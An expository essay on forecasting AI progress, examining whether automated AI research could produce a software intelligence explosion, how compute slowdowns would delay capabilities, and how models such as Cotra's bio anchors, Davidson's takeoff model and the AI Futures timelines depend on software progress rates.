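Suppose AI systems did become good enough to do all the research. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still accelerate, because better methods would let it run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they would find still better methods. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research effort. A simple model used in the economics of innovation shows why:

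yearly growth rate of efficiency = constant × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort and A is the efficiency of current methods. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort are λ/β. If this ratio is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes methods four times as efficient.

When AI does all the research on fixed chips, research input R grows in proportion to efficiency A, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up as efficiency improves only if returns, λ/β, are above 1. With invented figures of λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, returns are 1.6, and a tenfold gain in efficiency doubles the growth rate. If β is instead 1.6, returns are 0.5, and the same gain cuts the growth rate to about a sixth.

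*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether progress in methods could accelerate if AI did the research. The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop: better methods would increase the research AI can do, which would improve the methods further. Research effort would then grow as fast as the methods improved, so returns to that effort above 1 would be enough to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report among studies which find that past progress in methods was not enough to sustain acceleration without such a loop. In a 2024 survey of the evidence, Erdil and colleagues found that returns above 1 were possible in software, but the estimates were imperfect and varied between fields.

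In the speedrun, a 1% gain took about as much work when a run lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half. This implies a β surprisingly close to zero, and therefore very high returns. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In agriculture and semiconductors, keeping up a steady rate of progress has required more and more research.

### Can labour replace experiments?

The model above leaves out experiments. If research needs them and the number of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers may just mean that each waits longer to run an experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far labour can replace compute in research, using the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means the two can largely replace each other, and a value below 1 means a shortage of either holds research back.

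If compute and labour start out equal and have equal weight in the standard formula, multiplying labour by 100 while compute stays the same raises research effort 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort does not quite double, and adding even more researchers could never raise it beyond double. Whitfill and Wu show that, in this second case, the loop can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans would accelerate too. They consider this fairly implausible.

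The elasticity estimate is based on 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys a lot more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are probably good substitutes.

| What labour is combined with | Estimated elasticity | With compute prices calculated differently | Data from 2020 onwards |
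| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research compute | 2.58 | 0.89 | 1.49 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest model | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.77 |

The two rows imply opposite answers. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more compute per employee, so compute looks like a good substitute for labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Companies went on paying for such experiments, so experiments look like something that labour can't replace. (A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

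Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but one check lowers the favourable estimate from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The Epoch AI figure for OpenAI suggests that research used several times more compute than final training. A different ratio would matter only if it had changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

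The choice between the two rows depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large runs. The transformer and Muon show that some important small experiments do. But the mistake that Chinchilla corrected made almost no difference in small runs. A laboratory that could test only small models might keep making progress but miss such errors.

### Two assessments from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, tried to work out how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

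returns to research effort × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three terms exceeds 1. They set the returns at 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, meaning that the index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional index point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

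Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point adds 9% to productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and it covers only people's own productivity, whereas research also needs compute. But 9% is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, enough to cross the threshold.

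The threshold is no more certain, because it assumes the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. If the gain for all training is tenfold, as Anson Ho later judged, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably sped up too, which would bring the returns back down. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but may become so. Their numbers are better evidence that it may become strong enough than that it isn't yet.

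Compute could also limit the loop after researchers have found the ideas. Their calculation treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable, but a method that helps only in large runs adds little when compute is fixed. In an extreme case they describe, capability stops rising once better methods need more compute than is available. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs, and might find other methods if compute stopped growing.

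The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for training or experiments. It can therefore show when AI labour might replace human labour, but not whether a shortage of chips would stop progress.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply that it falls short by a factor of only 1.7. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. In METR's coding tests, Anthropic's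 Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam also points out that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI completed entirely on its own, although Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks.

Naam grants that the OpenAI and METR tasks are not directly comparable. His evidence counts strongly against the idea that AI can already run a research programme alone. It is a weaker measure of the loop, because a system that needs frequent help can still make researchers much faster. It is also of little use for judging whether finding better methods requires more compute, because an AI that completed every task unaided would still need chips for its experiments.

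## How do the proportions change a forecast?

Forecasters often project effective compute. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and software progress multiplies that by 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Because 2 × 6 gives the same result as 4 × 3, the split affects the forecast only when one of the rates changes, and many forecasters expect compute growth to slow.

Forecasting a date from effective compute also requires an assumption about how capability responds to effective compute. The usual assumption is that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests two measures that might behave this way, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate). The assumption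 makes little sense for an ordinary benchmark score, which can't go above 100%.

### A slowdown, worked through

Suppose growth in compute falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, which is half on a logarithmic scale. If software progress is independent of compute, it continues at 3-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, and progress slows to log 6 / log 12, or 72%, of its former pace.

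But software progress may depend on the growth of compute, either because researchers need chips for experiments or because some methods help only in larger runs. If all of it does, the rate of software progress also halves on the logarithmic scale, from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year. The table shows these cases, one in between, and two with faster software progress. The last column gives the time a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take. Without the slowdown, that increase would take 3.7 years with software progress of 3-fold a year and 2.5 years with 10-fold.

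| Software progress before the slowdown | Part that depends on compute growth | Software progress after | Growth of effective compute after | New pace relative to the old | Years for a 10,000-fold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | None | 3-fold | 6-fold | 72% | 5.1 |
| 3-fold | Half | 2.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 61% | 6.1 |
| 3-fold | All | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 50% | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | None | 10-fold | 20-fold | 81% | 3.1 |
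| 10-fold | All | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold | 50% | 5.0 |

One formula covers every row:

new pace / old pace = 1 − (1 − r) × (s + d × (1 − s))

Here, s is compute's share of the growth in effective compute, which is 56% when compute grows 4-fold and software 3-fold. d is the share of software progress that depends on compute growth, and r is the ratio of compute's new growth to its old growth, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

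If all software progress depends on compute (d is 1), s drops out of the formula and the delay is the same whatever the split. The split has its largest effect when d is 0. The uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' halving time puts compute's share for language at 45% to 73%, and over that range the new pace falls from 78% to 64% of the old one. Moving d from 0 to 1 in the worked example lowers the pace more, from 72% to 50%. A forecaster would therefore benefit more from knowing how much of the software progress would have happened without the growth in compute than from knowing compute's past share precisely.

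The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the logarithmic assumption in its current model. In the August 2026 version, the best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. If the 12-fold growth in the example produced that 15-point gain, the slowdown would reduce it to 10.8 points with independent software progress and 7.5 with fully dependent progress. The group warns that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

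### Cotra's forecast of 2050

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) shows how much a forecast date can depend on the software rate. Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford the compute to train a transformative model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. The central estimates ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, based on what a human brain computes between birth and age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on all the computation by nervous systems in evolutionary history.

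She then projected how fast developers would approach these amounts. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her median forecast was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

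With a software halving time of two and a half years, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year, the product of 1.9-fold growth from compute and 1.3-fold growth from software. The later estimate of software progress in language models is far higher, at 3-fold a year. If software had progressed at that rate from 2025 and everything else had gone as Cotra assumed, the effective compute she expected in 2052 would arrive in about 2039. This calculation is rough because it ignores the upper limits she put on each trend, but it is consistent with the Epoch AI newsletter's judgement that underestimating software progress may have made her date more than a decade too late.

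*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, quotes the passage in which Cotra chose the rate. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet, which found a halving time of 16 months. She chose a longer one because large groups of researchers work directly on narrow benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet optimise the training of a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

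Astral Codex Ten attributes the low rate to the easy target, AlexNet's accuracy, because measured progress is faster on harder targets. That explanation is not convincing for this study, because Hernandez and Brown found almost the same halving time for the harder ResNet-50 target. The ImageNet study gave a yearly gain of 1.7-fold, which Cotra reduced to about 1.3, and the later language study gave 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of study accounts for roughly 70% of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and her adjustment accounts for the rest. The interval for language extends down to 1.5-fold, not far above her figure, so the size of her error is uncertain too. By 2022, she had moved her own median to 2040.

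### Models in which AI speeds up research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts from a similar idea but concentrates on the final stage of progress towards AI that can do all cognitive tasks. He estimated that such an AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value. In the worked example, that increase takes 3.7 years at the original rates and between 5.1 and 7.4 years after the slowdown.

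Those figures leave out the main feature of his model: AI takes over more of the research as it crosses the gap. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his own account of the work, assumes that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on better algorithms. The model divides hardware and software research into many tasks. How fast methods improve depends on the fraction of tasks AI can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments. Fewer chips therefore slow software progress somewhat, so d lies between 0 and 1. But in the model, a new method multiplies training compute by the same factor in small and large runs. The Epoch AI newsletter makes the same criticism of such models in general, since none explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of software progress.

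With Davidson's original settings, the model gave a date of about 2040. John Crox later put in Epoch AI's faster estimates of the inputs and assumed that AI could already do more of the research than Davidson had thought. Astral Codex Ten reports that these two changes moved the date to 2030. The faster inputs alone moved it only to late 2034.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) added detail to this approach by tracking how well AI writes code and its research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets experiments. It also allows compute growth to slow as developers reach limits on chips, energy or investment. In most of its simulations, software still supplies most of the progress towards AI that matches human experts. A slowdown in compute therefore delays progress less than in a model where most progress comes from larger training runs, although it still reduces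 the number of experiments.

The first milestone in the model is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The August 2026 version estimates the effective compute required in three ways, using METR's time horizon, the leading company's revenue, and how much AI speeds up its programmers. In a simple version of the third method, one of the forecasters puts the current speedup at 2-fold and thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around spring 2028.

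That simple form has no term for compute. It extrapolates a trend in calendar time, which assumes that chips, staff and methods will all keep growing as they have. The full model drops this assumption. The August version also accounts for the need to train a new model before a better method has any effect, which somewhat slowed the later acceleration. The AI Futures Project still assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and one of its forecasters guesses that modelling data separately would push the dates back a little. Another forecaster lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because unknown problems usually cause delays. All the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

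### Longer tasks under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, starts from the most pessimistic row of the table. As in the model of AI-run research, the growth rate of the efficiency of methods, A, is proportional to R^λ / A^β, but here research effort, R, consists only of compute for experiments. If that compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, where R^λ and A^β rise equally fast. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of software efficiency. The researchers assume that compute for training and compute for experiments rise together, so the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

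They apply this to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, which a news outlet reported in September 2025. Converted into operations, the forecast has OpenAI's compute growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. If past trends continued, AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown it would reach that level in 2033. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate on month-long tasks by seven years. It would delay a 50% success rate on week-long tasks by only two years, because AI would reach that level while compute is still growing fast.

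Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and time horizon by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose methods were nearly the same at every size. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes of about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by 2.8. At that slope, 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute doubles the time horizon every 7.4 months, and the 3.5-fold growth in the "all" row doubles it every 14.7 months.

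The largest models fell slightly below the line. Allowing for such diminishing returns lengthens the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. But only two families of models support the slope, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast only slightly, because their numbers have grown too slowly to matter much. If labour has an estimated two-thirds of the weight in research and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could multiply much faster, but the forecast assumes that they make no difference. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against relying on that assumption for long.

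The derivation also assumes that the time horizon grew steadily, but Astral Codex Ten points to a kink in the trend around 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering. If that change caused part of the recent growth, the past ratio between compute and time horizon may be a poor guide. The delays are therefore best read as what would happen if chips were software's only source of progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, predicts that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. No row of the table includes this shift by companies from chips to methods.

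### Will compute growth slow before 2030?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models grows 5-fold a year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the largest training run's share of new chips doubles every year. Developers can sustain this for a time by training for longer or by taking chips from other uses. OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. It could double that share every year for a little over three years before it had no research compute left for experiments.

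Unless chip production speeds up, the growth of training compute should eventually fall towards 2.5-fold a year. If software progress continued independently at 3-fold a year, a fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 2.5-fold would reduce the overall pace of progress to 74% of its previous level. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the pace would drop to 57%.

The timing of a slowdown in compute is harder to judge. According to an essay that Epoch AI published after DeepSeek released its R1 model, compute can probably keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if investors pay for it. The essay also argues that better methods encourage them to pay, because a large training run is a better investment when it can achieve more. Spending on compute did rise more than a thousandfold while methods were improving fast. The essay acknowledges that demand could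 level off, as it did for ordinary computers after 2000, if AI cannot take over much more human work. The worked example assumes that the slowdown in compute has an outside cause, but if the essay's argument is right, slower software progress could also slow the growth of compute.

Other evidence points to an earlier slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues cite Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who argue in a 2025 analysis, also for Epoch AI, that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. OpenAI's spending forecast implies a slowdown from about 2028. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that one will begin in about four years, so around 2029.

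Growth in one component, compute for reinforcement learning, may slow sooner. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI notes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had said they could sustain this growth for only one to two more years, because reinforcement learning would soon take up most of their chips. Epoch AI concluded that the exceptional gains of 2024 and 2025 might not last. METR's findings at Anthropic show no sign of such a slowdown by autumn 2026, though one company is a small sample. One of the AI Futures forecasters also wrote in August 2026 that he expected more investment in AI than he had in December.

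Most of this evidence is consistent with compute growing at close to its recent rate until about 2028, then more slowly. But the case for a slowdown is based mainly on forecasts of spending and production, which can change within a year.

### Large developers, small developers and limits on chips

The Epoch AI essay on DeepSeek separates two effects of better methods. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and the performance effect lets the developers with the most compute reach a higher level. Distillation mostly has the access effect. According to the essay, DeepSeek's changes to V3's architecture should have both effects, because they should also help in larger runs than DeepSeek's own.

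How quickly access spreads depends on how quickly methods improve at small scale. If methods improve 3-fold a year at every scale, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's training compute and no prospect of getting more would reach the leader's current capability in 4.2 years. At 10-fold a year, it would take two years.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms give a reason to expect a longer wait. Using the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, they estimate the total gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold (3.5-fold a year) when compute grows as it did historically, but at only 155-fold (1.9-fold a year) for a training run that stays at 10^18 FLOP. At 1.9-fold a year, the small developer would need more than seven years. The wait may be even longer, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can't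 repeat.

Limits on chips, such as export controls, also set a country back further when software progress depends on compute. Suppose two countries start with equal effective compute, and restrictions hold one of them to 2-fold annual growth in compute while the other continues at 4-fold. With independent software progress of 3-fold a year in both, the restricted country has 32 times less effective compute after five years. If its software progress slows in proportion to its compute growth, it has about 500 times less. The second figure assumes that it can't copy its rival's methods. Copying would make up for having too few chips for experiments, but not help with methods that work well only in training runs larger than the country can carry out.

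For the same reason, a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement to ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. The proposal cites the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which strengthens its case for restricting research on algorithms as well. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve what initially took 243 times as much compute. At 1.9-fold a year, the figure would be about 23 times, so restricting research would be less urgent. This comparison applies a rate measured at 10^18 FLOP to runs a million times larger, where methods may improve faster or slower.

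Slowing research while compute keeps growing would be harder. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Forethought doubts that this can work if the most valuable methods gain more from larger runs. In 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly overlook, and the advantages of future methods might become as obvious once runs are large enough. Larger runs might also make new kinds of methods worthwhile, in which case past progress at fixed compute would be a poor guide to future progress.

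*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that filtering the training text helps when compute is limited but becomes useless or harmful with enough compute. Small experiments suggest that better data account for much of recent progress. If so, some of that progress may be worth more to small developers than to large ones.

### Why vision needs its own numbers

Cotra used a rate from image recognition to forecast AI in general, and that rate was probably too slow. Applying the proportions for language to vision could make a forecast too fast. Compute for the largest dedicated vision models grew only about sevenfold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.5-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months gives software progress of about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.8-fold annual growth in effective compute, well below the 12-fold in the language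 example. Compute contributes 30% of that growth, compared with 56% in the language example.

A slowdown in compute would therefore matter less for vision models. If their compute stopped growing and software progress continued, the pace would fall to 70% of its previous rate, compared with 44% in the language example. Both figures assume that software progress is independent of compute. There is less evidence for this in vision, because the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used only text. The vision rate also comes from models released up to 2022, and ImageNet's wrong labels make it hard to update.

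The growth of compute for language models is the better starting point for a forecast about an assistant that reads photographs and charts. The assistant's skill with images may still improve at a different rate from its skill with text. It can do a job that requires both only when the slower-improving skill is good enough, so a forecast that averages the two rates will tend to give too early a date.
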